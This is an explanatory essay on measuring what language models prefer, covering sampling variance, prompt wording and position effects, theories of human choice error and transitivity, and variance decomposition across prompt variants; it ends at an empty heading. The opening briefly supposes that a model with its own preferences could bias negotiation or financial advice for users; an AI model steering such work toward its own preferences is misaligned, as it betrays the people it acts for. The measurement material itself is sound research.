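# Sampling Noise and Prompt Effects in Measuring What Language Models Prefer

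## What does it mean to ask a language model for its preference more than once?

A language model is a computer program that responds to a piece of text, the prompt, with more text. To find out what a model prefers, researchers usually have it choose between many pairs of options and build a ranking from its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they picked. The results matter because people now use models to negotiate for them and advise them on saving, and a model with preferences of its own might bias that work in ways nobody asked for.

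A model that faces the same pair of options twice may choose differently. Sometimes this happens only because the software draws each answer at random. In other cases, someone has reworded the question, swapped the options or put the question in a new setting. Researchers who study human choice face a similar problem. If a person picks tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, one of those choices may be an *error*, a single response that departs from the preference the person holds at that time. Or her ranking of the two drinks may have changed, which is *preference instability*. Whether a model's changing answers look more like error or instability depends a good deal on whether they came from random sampling or a change in the question.

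Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. They use this definition to avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, mean only that a model behaves as if its choices came from some ordering of the options. Both definitions treat a preference as a pattern in choices and assume nothing about experience. That pattern has to hold across some range of occasions, but neither definition specifies whether the range includes different prompts or only repeated samples from one prompt.

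### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, the model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat the scores as fixed once the model and the prompt are fixed, so the randomness comes from the draw.

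Buchanan and Foster reduced this process to a single draw. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, and to reply with one letter. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on A and 30% on B. Someone who asks once sees only one letter and can't tell whether the split was 70 to 30 or 99 to 1. A model can also put some probability on tokens other than A and B. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put roughly a quarter of its probability on such tokens, even though the prompt asked for A or B only.

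*Temperature* controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Below 1, it widens the gaps between the scores, so the most likely token is drawn more often, and near zero that token is drawn almost every time. Very high temperatures push every token in the vocabulary towards the same probability, and the output becomes gibberish. At a temperature near zero, the model with the 70-to-30 split would nearly always answer A, and so would a model with a 51-to-49 split. A low temperature therefore makes answers repeatable but hides how close the probabilities were.

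Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama and calculate the split between A and B from its scores in one pass. Most companies with proprietary models hide these scores, so researchers have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. They also have to count when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the final letter then depends on every random draw along the way. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave their models up to 768 tokens of reasoning before the choice. Experimenters also can't always choose the temperature. According to the Amazon Web Services model card *Claude Fable 5*, that Anthropic model accepts only a temperature of 1.0, and users cannot switch off its reasoning.

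### The forced-choice question

Mazeika and colleagues put every pair to their models in one fixed format, and later studies use close relatives of it. With an invented pair of outcomes, it looks roughly like this:

> Which of these two outcomes would you prefer?
>
> Option A: A town opens a new library.
>
> Option B: A town opens a new swimming pool.
>
> Respond with only "A" or "B".

Researchers call this a *forced choice* because it leaves no room for "both" or "it depends". (Some studies do leave room. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares what models state with what they choose, also tried a version with one answer for equal preference and another for "cannot decide".)

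The *choice probability* is the chance that the model picks a given option of the pair, say the library, under a stated prompt and sampling setting. It refers to the library rather than the letter A, so a researcher who swaps the options has to track which letter stands for which option. A *prompt variant* is one exact text of the question, with fixed wording, option order, labels and answer format. Replacing A and B with 1 and 2 makes a new variant, which may have a different choice probability.

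A *paraphrase* is a rewording meant to leave the question's meaning unchanged. "Which of these would you rather see happen?" is a paraphrase of the question about the town. Mazeika and colleagues tried paraphrases and other surface changes: typing errors, unusual capitalization, labels such as Red and Blue, and translations into six other languages.

A *frame* describes the same options in a way that may change their emphasis, their reference point or the implied purpose of the question. "The town gives up its planned pool and opens a library" still describes the library option, but it also shows what the town loses. Trhlik and colleagues changed the implied purpose by placing each question inside a writing task, such as a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, so that the model had to choose while doing the task. They also asked the question with no task attached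 and found that this acted as another frame, in which the models reasoned in a formal, hedged, essay-like style. Researchers therefore can't remove framing just by removing the context. The line between paraphrase and frame is also not sharp, and Mazeika and colleagues call their own mild rewordings "framing variations".

A *position effect* is a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label, regardless of its content. Buchanan and Foster isolated it by offering models the same portfolio twice, once as A and once as B. A model free of the effect would split its probability evenly, but for nine of the twelve models, one of the two letters received more than 95% of it on average. The effect is harmless to an investor when the portfolios are identical but could decide the choice when they differ slightly, so Buchanan and Foster ran their other comparisons in both orders to cancel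 it out. Researchers disagree about what the effect shows about a model's preferences. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) argues that a model whose choice flips with the order or the labels is responding to surface form and expresses no preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the same behaviour as a sign of indifference.

### Ten repeats and ten rewordings

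Suppose a researcher runs two experiments to find out whether a language model prefers the library or the pool, asking ten times in each. In the repeat experiment, she sends the same prompt ten times, each time in a fresh conversation at a temperature of 1. In the rewording experiment, she writes ten paraphrases of the prompt and sends each one once, at the same temperature. Both experiments produce five answers for the library and five for the pool.

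The question stayed the same throughout the repeat experiment, so all the variation in the answers came from random sampling. This variation in choices across repeated runs of the same prompt variant is called *sampling variance*. The even split suggests that the choice probability for this variant is near a half, but ten answers give only a rough estimate. A model that picks the library 70% of the time would still produce an even split in about one in ten such experiments.

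Repeated questioning is in this respect a cleaner experiment with a model than with a person, because a model in a fresh conversation has no record of its earlier answers and starts from the same place each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a study of noise in models' test scores, points out that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, so nobody can collect fully independent repeats from them. A person who hears the same question ten times may stick to her earlier answer, or get bored and vary it.

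The rewording experiment is harder to interpret because both the wording and the random draw changed between answers. Two very different models could have produced the same five-to-five result. One has a choice probability of one half under every wording, so rewording the question is equivalent to repeating it. The other almost always picks the library under five of the wordings and the pool under the other five, so its answers depend almost entirely on the wording. *Prompt variance* is the variation in choice probability across prompt variants after sampling variance is removed. It is zero for the first model and large for the second.

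Researchers could tell these models apart by collecting ten answers per wording, but not by collecting only one. The coin-flipping model would choose the library roughly five times under each wording, whereas the wording-driven model would choose it all ten times under some wordings and never under the others. Adding up all hundred answers would hide this difference again, because both models would choose the library about fifty times in total.

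The coin-flipping model may be indifferent, but a model that followed one of two opposed rankings at random would produce the same tally. The wording-driven model is odder because it answers each wording consistently, yet its answer changes between wordings that were supposed to ask the same question. If the ten texts do mean the same thing, something irrelevant is affecting its choices. If a few of them framed the choice differently, the model may have answered several different questions, and changing its answer might be sensible.

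Turning the temperature down removes most of the sampling noise but not the effect of wording. At a setting near zero, the repeat experiment would give the same answer nearly every time unless the two options were almost exactly tied, while the wording-driven model would stay as divided between wordings as before. *Mind the Gap* used a temperature of zero with five differently worded templates, and argued that its results therefore reflect genuine leanings of the models, free of sampling noise. But answers at zero temperature repeat largely because of the setting, so the repetition is not evidence that a leaning would survive a new wording. In this design, that evidence comes from comparing answers across the five templates.

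Raising the temperature does not reveal a hidden preference. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models as booking agents, retested five models that kept choosing the same position in the list, this time at a temperature of 0.7. Four continued to do so. The fifth stopped, but price only weakly influenced its choices.

### Why the choice of noise matters

Wang warns that readers cannot interpret a reported noise figure without knowing which kind of noise it measures. Wang is writing about test scores, but the warning also applies to preferences, where the best-known claims depend on which noise the researchers removed by averaging.

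Mazeika and colleagues asked most of their prompts ten times at a temperature of 1.0, put the options in both orders, and pooled the answers into one probability for each pair. A pooled probability of one half can come from a model that chooses at random, or from one that always answers A and so picks a different option in each order. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average value with random scatter around it. They judged the coherence of the choices partly by that fit and partly by how rarely the choices formed a cycle, with one outcome beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. Cycles fell below 1% for the largest models, and they concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. Wang and colleagues, who shuffled the positions and also used a temperature of 1.0, also found that preferences become stronger and more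 coherent with capability.

Both studies treat the draw and the option order as noise around something steadier. Trhlik and colleagues also measured the effect of the surrounding task. They had models choose between countries on traits such as which has the more interesting culture, and tested whether changing one feature of the set-up shifted the choices significantly. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the temperature produced a significant shift in 5% of the comparisons tested, paraphrasing in 10%, and changing the writing job in 37%. The paraphrase figure rests on only 3 comparisons out of 30, so the gap between 5% and 10% deserves little weight, but the gap between those two and 37% is much harder to dismiss. A researcher who treats the writing job as noise will report one ranking with some scatter around it, whereas Trhlik and colleagues report a family of rankings that depends on context.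 Chawla and colleagues go further, arguing that even when the prompt stays fixed, contradictory choices are not sampling noise around a single ranking.

"Coherence" also has more than one meaning in these arguments. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked mostly at tasks with a correct or desired answer and asked what share of a model's error comes from inconsistency rather than from a systematic tendency towards the same wrong answer. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. These results mostly do not contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because variation around a known target is a different quantity from agreement among choices that have no right answer. The noise differs too, because on two of the tests Hägele and colleagues gave the model a new random set of worked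 examples with every sample. The variance they report there therefore combines sampling noise with the effect of a changed prompt.

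## How do theories of human choice tell error from a changing preference?

People who answer the same question twice often give different answers, even when money depends on it. Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, analysed an experiment in which 142 people in Berlin chose between two lotteries in each of 91 pairs. When the same people repeated all the pairs about two weeks later, they reversed about 29% of their choices on average. Yet the lottery that most people chose stayed the same in 87 of the 91 pairs. Comparing only the group's totals would have missed most of the reversals.

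People may change their minds over two weeks, but they also reverse themselves within a single sitting. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, gave 155 people the same gambles four times in one session. Any two of a person's answers to the same question disagreed about 19% of the time. Another 28 people answered a different set of gambles twelve times over three days, and their answers disagreed 24% of the time. To test whether the preceding questions swayed people, Spicer and colleagues repeated the gambles sometimes in the same order and sometimes in a new one, but the order made no difference.

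These rates are typical. Kovalenko and colleagues report that earlier research usually found rates of 20% to 30%, and close to half for some tasks. Spicer and colleagues trace the finding back to a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee.

### Where the models put the randomness

How often someone reverses a choice can't show whether she made an error or changed her mind. Theories of choice attribute randomness to different sources, so the same answer can be an error under one theory and a sincere choice under another.

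In a *fixed-utility model*, each option has one constant value for the person, and noise enters at the moment of choice. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the classic version in 1927. The person senses each option's value with a random disturbance and picks whichever comes out higher. If the disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve of the same width for every option, then

P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / s)

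where u_A and u_B are the two constant values, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two disturbances, and Φ converts the scaled gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one standard deviation gives 84%. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model of this family to the choices of language models.

In 1959 Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, proposed a simpler rule that gives each option a positive value v:

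P(A over B) = v_A / (v_A + v_B)

Under Luce's rule, if tea has a value of 3 and coffee a value of 1, a person picks tea 75% of the time. Kovalenko and colleagues place Thurstone and Luce in separate classes, because Thurstone puts the noise in the values and Luce puts it in the choice rule. This difference matters little for a choice between two options, since in both theories an error is a choice of the lower-valued option, and errors become more common as the values get closer. The first experiment by Spicer and colleagues fits that pattern. People contradicted themselves less often when one gamble had a much higher average payout than the other.

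The size of the value gap between two options can't fully explain how consistently people choose between them, though. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, repeats an old counterexample about someone who is indifferent between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and picks each half the time. If one dollar is added to the Rome trip, she will always take it over the plain Rome trip, but she will still choose it over Paris only about half the time. If only the gap mattered, a dollar that settles the choice between the two Rome trips should also settle the choice between Paris and Rome plus a dollar.

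The *tremble model* ignores the gap altogether. The person has a definite preference and picks the wrong option with a constant probability e, as if her hand sometimes slipped:

P(A over B) = 1 − e if she prefers A, and e if she prefers B

If e is 0.1, she would choose $1 over $100 one time in ten, which is hard to believe. People also often choose each option of a pair close to half the time, and a tremble can account for that only if the error rate is near one half. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, call such a theory unsatisfying. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) uses a more general version of the model, which keeps the preference constant but lets the probability of a mistake differ between pairs.

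A *random-preference model* contains no errors. At each choice the person draws a whole ranking of the options from several possible rankings, and follows it exactly. The chance that she picks A over B is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B:

P(A over B) = sum of P(ranking), over all rankings with A above B

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) credit this model to Block and Marschak, who published it in 1960. Their paper is a critical commentary on Kalenscher and colleagues' *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden later called the model "random preference", while Regenwetter and his co-authors call it a mixture model.

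Suppose a woman picks tea over coffee three times in four. Under a fixed-utility or tremble model, she always prefers tea, and each choice of coffee is an error. Under a random-preference model, she prefers coffee whenever she picks it, so she makes no errors. All three models can produce a 75% rate, so researchers can't tell which is right just by repeating this one question and counting the answers.

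People may also vary their answers deliberately, which is neither an error nor a change of preference. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to choose between the same lotteries several times in a row, after warning them that the question would repeat. A large majority still varied their answers. Forgetting can't explain this, and it seems unlikely that so many people changed their minds between repetitions. Some participants also paid a small fee to let a coin decide. When only one answer will count for payment, varying the answers works much like tossing a coin, and someone who can't decide which lottery is better may prefer that to committing to one. Her preferences, including her wish to mix, are stable, but a researcher who fitted a tremble model would record about half her answers as mistakes.

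### Asking twice in a session, and again later

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum developed the *true-and-error model* to measure errors and changes of preference separately. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) count misreading a question, forgetting part of it, adding up the information wrongly or pressing the wrong button as errors. A true change of preference occurs when the person starts to weigh the information differently, for instance by caring more about the size of a prize and less about the odds.

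The experimenter asks each question twice within a short session, hiding the repeat among other questions and swapping the sides on which the options appear, and then repeats the whole session many times. The model's main assumption is that a person's true preference may change between sessions but not within one. If she contradicts herself within a session, one of the two answers must therefore be an error.

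Let e be the probability of an error on a single answer, and suppose that errors occur independently. Two answers disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that the first is wrong and the second right is e(1 − e), and the chance of the opposite is the same, so

P(disagree within a session) = 2e(1 − e)

The formula holds whichever option she prefers, so the experimenter can estimate how often she slips without knowing her preference. If her answers disagree in 20% of sessions, e is about 0.11. (The equation has a second solution, 0.89, but that would mean she picks the option she doesn't want 89% of the time.) The error rate is only a little over half the disagreement rate because an error in either answer alone makes the two differ.

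Repeats within a session therefore measure error but can't reveal whether a preference lasts. Repeats in different sessions pick up both sources of variation at once. Three imaginary people show why an experimenter needs both kinds:

| Person | Disagreement within a session | Disagreement between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers tea, with an error rate of 0.11 | 20% | 20% |
| Prefers tea in a random half of sessions and coffee in the rest, with an error rate of 0.11 | 20% | 50% |
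| Draws a new ranking at every choice, with tea or coffee on top equally often, and makes no errors | 50% | 50% |

Within a session, the steady tea drinker looks the same as the person whose taste changes from session to session. Between sessions, that changeable person looks the same as the one who draws a new ranking every time. Even both measurements together can't distinguish the person who draws new rankings from someone who has no preference and answers by tossing a mental coin, because both would disagree with themselves half the time within and between sessions. The true-and-error model would assign both an error rate of one half.

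The answers also reveal how often each preference holds. Let p be the share of sessions in which a person truly prefers tea. She answers "tea" twice in a session with probability

P(tea, tea) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

because either she prefers tea and makes no error, or she prefers coffee and makes two. With p at 0.7 and e at 0.1, she answers "tea" twice in 57% of sessions, "coffee" twice in 25%, and gives one of each in 18%. Overall she picks tea 66% of the time. If each answer were an independent draw at that rate, she would answer "tea" twice in only 44% of sessions. The extra agreement comes from a preference that lasts through the session.

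Birnbaum applied the model to 22 students, who chose between gambles in 30 short sessions within two hours. Each question came up 60 times, twice per session. The students reversed their choices 13.5% of the time within a session and 18.1% between sessions. If their preferences had never changed, the two figures should have matched, so error alone would account for about three quarters of the reversals between sessions. The rest points to changing preferences, and 14 of the 22 students showed evidence of them. The changes seem gradual, because for 21 of the students, reversals became more common as the gap between sessions grew.

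The division into sessions is partly a convenience. Birnbaum's sessions lasted a few minutes each, whereas Spicer and colleagues held theirs on different days. Like Birnbaum, they found that two answers agreed less often when more rounds of questions separated them. But once they accounted for the number of rounds, it made no difference whether the answers came from the same day. If preferences drift steadily as people work through the questions, some of the drift must happen within a session, and the true-and-error model will count it as error. Birnbaum accepts that treating preferences as fixed within a session is an approximation, and reports that the model's test of fit correctly rejected simulated data in which they changed during a session.

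A tendency to repeat or avoid the kind of choice one has just made could also distort the estimates. Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, tested for this with 204 people. Each person faced twelve pairs of lotteries twice, fifty questions apart. One presentation came right after a pair in which most people would take the riskier lottery, and the other came right after a pair in which most would take the safer one. The preceding choice had no detectable effect. This suggests that short-term carry-over is not a serious problem, but the test did not address slow drift.

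The simple model also assumes that a person is equally likely to make an error whichever option she prefers. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) used a version with two error rates per question and had 220 people answer each question four times. This approach takes a lot of data, and according to *Individual true and error model* (2020), a study of individuals often needs several sessions of an hour or more from each person.

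### Choices that go round in circles

Regenwetter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inconsistency, giving different answers to the same question and holding preferences that contradict one another. A person's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Preferences can vary a great deal over time and still be transitive at every moment. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports this combination in people with damage to part of the frontal lobes.

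Because answers vary, researchers have to restate transitivity in terms of choice probabilities. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how roundworms choose between smells, sets out the standard conditions. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. (A moderate version uses the smaller of them.)

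Fixed-utility models of the Thurstone and Luce type always satisfy the strong condition, because the gaps in value add up. If tea has a value of 6, coffee 2 and water 1 in Luce's formula, then tea beats coffee 75% of the time, coffee beats water 67% of the time, and tea beats water 86% of the time.

Random preferences can violate even the weak condition. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a student whose adviser always picks the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the places rank ABC from nearest to farthest on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. When the student offers her two places, she picks A over B on two of the three days, B over C on two, and C over A on two. Her choices form a cycle, although she follows a sensible ranking every day. Strong stochastic transitivity would require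 her to choose A over C at least two thirds of the time, but she does so only one third of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in 1785 for majority votes among three people.

Random preferences do have a limit, which researchers call the *triangle inequality*. A single ranking can place A above B and B above C, but it can't then also place C above A. At most two of these three statements can be true of any ranking, so when a person draws from several rankings, the three rates can add up to no more than 2:

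P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The adviser's rates add up to exactly 2, so they just satisfy the triangle inequality. This inequality is weaker than strong stochastic transitivity. Any rates that meet the strong condition also satisfy the inequality, but the adviser's rates satisfy the inequality and still violate the strong condition.

A person who fails this test may still have a fixed preference and make errors more often on some questions than on others. In the same story, Regenwetter and colleagues describe another adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. He looks more sensible, but his rates for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce without errors. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that if anyone's rationality is in doubt, it is his. Birnbaum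 uses the same rates to argue the opposite. A person who always ranked A first, B second and C third would produce them if she made errors on 10% of her answers to each of the first two questions and 30% of her answers to the third.

The best-known evidence for circular preferences in people comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In 1969 he selected eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to choosing in circles, and had them choose twenty times between each pair of five gambles. He counted a gamble as preferred if a person chose it most of the time, and concluded that some people's preferences were intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed his data with the triangle inequality. Six of the eight people's choice rates broke it, but only one person's did so by more than chance would explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't preselected, using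 updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Two of the 54 sets of choices broke the inequality significantly, both from the same student. In their view, people's rankings vary from moment to moment but are transitive nearly all the time.

Birnbaum objects that this method can miss real circular preferences because it uses only the overall choice rate for each pair. One student in his experiment mostly gave transitive answers at first, but chose in a circle every time over the last eight sessions. The student's average rates over all thirty sessions still comfortably satisfied the triangle inequality. Birnbaum had picked gambles that might provoke such behaviour. In one set, the prizes depended on whether a marble was red, white or blue. Gamble X paid $15, $15 and $3, Y paid $10 whatever the colour, and Z paid $27, $5 and $5. X pays more than Y on two of the three colours, Y pays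 more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Anyone who picks the gamble that wins on more colours will therefore choose in a circle without making an error or changing their mind. One student did so almost throughout. By analysing whole patterns of answers within each session, Birnbaum found significant circular preferences in seven of the 22 students, at least some of the time. The most common pattern was still transitive for 20 of the 22.

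Response times can also help tell circles from noise. People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are nearly tied, which is also when noise can most easily change their choice. If noise caused the circles, most of them should include at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, checked this in two older experiments, counting a choice as slow if it took longer than that person's median time. In one experiment, 54% of the circles contained no slow choice, and in the other, 90%. This count would also include circles from someone like the student's adviser, who might decide quickly every day. But their full method, which combines response times with choice rates, also accounts for people who switch between transitive rankings, and it still identified a substantial number of circles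 as genuine. In a common kind, a person repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger prize, which took her back to where she started.

These results make it hard to dismiss all human circles as noise, although the argument from response times depends on speed being a good guide to strength of preference. A circle alone also doesn't show that preferences are unstable, because it can come from changing preferences that are each transitive, as in Condorcet's example, or from a rule that never changes, as with the person who counts winning colours.

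### Why no human repeat is exact

All these methods treat a later answer as a repeat of an earlier one, but people remember some of their answers, and their mood and attention change. Experimenters can only reduce the problem. Regenwetter and colleagues mixed in a variety of other gambles to make earlier choices harder to recall. Wilcox put a short survey between the two halves of his experiment, but still had to assume that people carried no memory of the first half into the second. Birnbaum and Wan call repeats within a session "replications" and treat them as interchangeable, but they call repeats across sessions "repetitions" because the person may have learned something in between.

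Practice seems to make people more consistent. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), the vast majority of participants made no more than one "mistaken" choice by the fifth time they faced the same options. The paper supports experimental economists' common habit of discarding people's early choices and treating the later ones as closer to their true preferences, but it warns that too many repeats will tire people.

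The experiments by Spicer and colleagues cast some doubt on that habit. Their participants also became more consistent over time, but in the first experiment they moved towards whichever gamble was less likely to give the worst result, not towards the one with the higher average payout. They may have been discovering what they really wanted, or they may have settled on a shortcut to get through a long list of questions. In several older experiments, including those of Hey and Orme in 1994 and Ballinger and Wilcox in 1997, people also moved towards safer choices as they went on, but Wilcox's 204 participants showed no such drift.

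## How can the two kinds of variation be separated?

A researcher can ask the library-or-pool question under several prompt variants, repeat each variant many times, and then divide the variation in the answers into one part from sampling and one from the prompt. For a choice between two options, the two parts add up exactly to the total.

### One pair of options

Count each answer as 1 if the model picks the library and 0 if it picks the pool. If the choice probability under one prompt variant is p, the answers under that variant average p. Their variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

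p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the model answers 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance of its answers to a single prompt variant is p(1 − p). This variance is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and zero when the model always gives the same answer. Averaging p(1 − p) over the variants gives the sampling variance.

Now pool the answers, with equal numbers from each variant, and write m for the average choice probability. The pooled answers are still ones and zeros, so their total variance is m(1 − m), or m − m². The sampling variance equals m minus the average of p². The variance of p between variants equals the average of p² minus m². Adding the two cancels the average of p² and leaves m − m²:

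m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between variants

The last term is the prompt variance. Statisticians call this identity the law of total variance, and Wang applies it to test scores, with test questions in place of prompt variants.

Here is how it works out for three imaginary models, each tested under eight variants:

| Model | Chance of picking the library | Sampling variance | Prompt variance | Total |
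|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipping | 0.5 under all eight | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wording-driven | 1 under four, 0 under four | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leaning | 0.9 under four, 0.1 under four | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The total is the same for all three because it depends only on the overall rate. The square root of the prompt variance is easier to interpret. For the leaning model it is 0.4, so the choice probability under each variant is 40 percentage points from the average.

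If half the variants list the library first and half list the pool first, a model that always answers A has the same variances as the wording-driven model.

Two answers to the same variant disagree with a probability of twice the sampling variance, which is 18% for the leaning model. If the variant is picked at random for each answer, the probability is twice the total variance, or 50%. The arithmetic is the same as in Birnbaum's true-and-error model, with prompt variants in place of sessions, but that alone doesn't make rewording a prompt equivalent to a person changing their mind.

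### Why a few samples exaggerate the effect of the prompt

The formula needs the true choice probabilities. A researcher who can't read them from the model's scores has to estimate each one from the share of answers in which the model chose the library, and that share contains sampling noise.

Suppose she collects ten answers per variant from the coin-flipping model. Each share has a variance of p(1 − p)/10, or 0.025, even though the wording has no effect. The highest and lowest of the eight counts will typically differ by four or five answers out of ten. If she calculates the variance of the shares and calls it prompt variance, she will report about 0.025 when the true value is zero. The square root of 0.025 is about 0.16, so rewording the question would appear to typically shift the model's share by 16 percentage points.

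To correct for this, she subtracts the variance that sampling alone would produce. If s is the observed share for a variant and K is the number of answers per variant, then

prompt variance ≈ variance of s between variants − average of s(1 − s) / (K − 1)

The divisor is K − 1 because s(1 − s) tends to be slightly too small. For the coin-flipping model with ten answers, it averages 0.225 instead of 0.25. Dividing 0.225 by 9 gives 0.025, which cancels the false effect. For the leaning model, the correction subtracts only about 0.009, because its answers vary much less within each variant.

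Testing more wordings doesn't remove the error, because the share measured for each new wording is just as noisy. Wang checked this with a mathematics test, using a thousand answers per question from each model to establish the true variances. In a comparison of two models with only five answers per question and no correction, the estimated variance between questions was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The correction reduced the error to an acceptable level.

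The same problem occurs when researchers estimate the abilities of many models and then ask how much those abilities differ. *Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measuring AI systems, again corrects for it by subtracting the average squared error of the estimates.

The correction is right on average but not in every experiment. With eight variants and ten answers each, the corrected figure for a coin-flipping model will often fall between about −0.013 and 0.013, so a result of 0.01 is no evidence that wording matters. Statistical software often reports negative estimates as zero, because a true variance can't be negative. With one answer per variant, the correction can't be computed, because every share is 0 or 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

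### From one pair to a whole ranking

Researchers usually want a ranking of many options, and a prompt's wording may affect some comparisons more than others. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, extends the separation to many questions and several sources of variation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the theory for researchers who use language models to grade text.

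To apply it to preferences, a researcher puts every pair of options to the model under every prompt variant, several times each. Statisticians call this a crossed design. They then treat each answer as a sum:

answer = overall mean + pair + prompt + pair × prompt + repeat

The pair term reflects how strongly the model favours one option in a pair. The prompt term is how far a wording shifts the answers to all pairs in the same direction. The pair × prompt term, or interaction, covers a wording's effects on particular pairs. The repeat term covers the remaining differences between repeats of the same pair under the same wording. If the researcher asks about each pair only once under each wording, she can't separate the interaction from the repeat noise.

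The pairs and prompts are *random effects*, meaning that the researcher treats those in the study as samples from larger sets and estimates how much each set varies. If she instead treated her eight prompts as the only ones that matter, her conclusions would apply only to those eight. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained.

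Suppose the town may build a library, a pool or a park, and the model compares each with leaving the site empty. These are its choice probabilities under three wordings:

| Wording | Library | Pool | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Cautious | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Outdoor-themed | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The cautious wording lowers all three by ten points but doesn't change the ranking. The outdoor-themed wording reverses the ranking but doesn't change the average. An experiment with only one pair can't distinguish these effects, so both count as prompt variance.

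A uniform shift cancels when a researcher compares two options measured under the same wording. It matters when she cares about the level, for instance if she wants to know whether the model would build the library at least three times in four. With V variants and K repeats of each, the error variance in comparing options is

(pair × prompt variance) / V + (repeat variance) / (V × K)

An estimate of the level has an additional error of prompt variance / V. Extra repeats shrink only the term that contains K, so repeating one wording more times cannot remove the interaction.

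Whether a change counts as uniform also depends on how the researcher codes the answers. A wording might make the model choose the first option more often. If she codes choices by position, this shift is uniform. If she codes them by content and shows each pair in only one order, it raises the counts for some options and lowers them for others, so it appears as an interaction and can distort the ranking.

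In Kishore's simulation, three models grade 120 written requests to a professor for more time, five times under each of four versions of the instructions. Repeated grades from the same model and instructions agree closely, scoring between 0.91 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the reliability of a single grade drops to 0.74 if it has to hold for other models and instructions too.

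Both figures follow from the same variances. The quirks of the model and instructions count as signal when both stay fixed, because they recur in every repeat, but as error when the result is supposed to hold more widely. Kishore built the variances into the data, so the size of the gap between the figures is not evidence about real models. Four versions of the instructions were also too few to estimate the variance of their uniform shifts precisely. The estimate was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

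Real interactions can be much larger. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines probes, which are detectors trained on a model's internal activity. Only 0.8% of the variance in the probe results came from overall differences between the models. Much more came from differences in how the models responded to the "wrapper", the prompt text around the test items. Unlimited test items would have raised the reliability coefficient only from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would have raised it to 0.541.

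The probe study also shows that treating prompt variants as independent can overstate reliability when the variants share text. Its 36 wrappers came from combining six texts of one kind with six of another. The estimated reliability of the full design was 0.629 when the wrappers were treated as independent, but 0.257 when the analysis accounted for the shared texts. A preference study that combines six wordings with six sets of labels would have the same structure.

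### Messing's safety study

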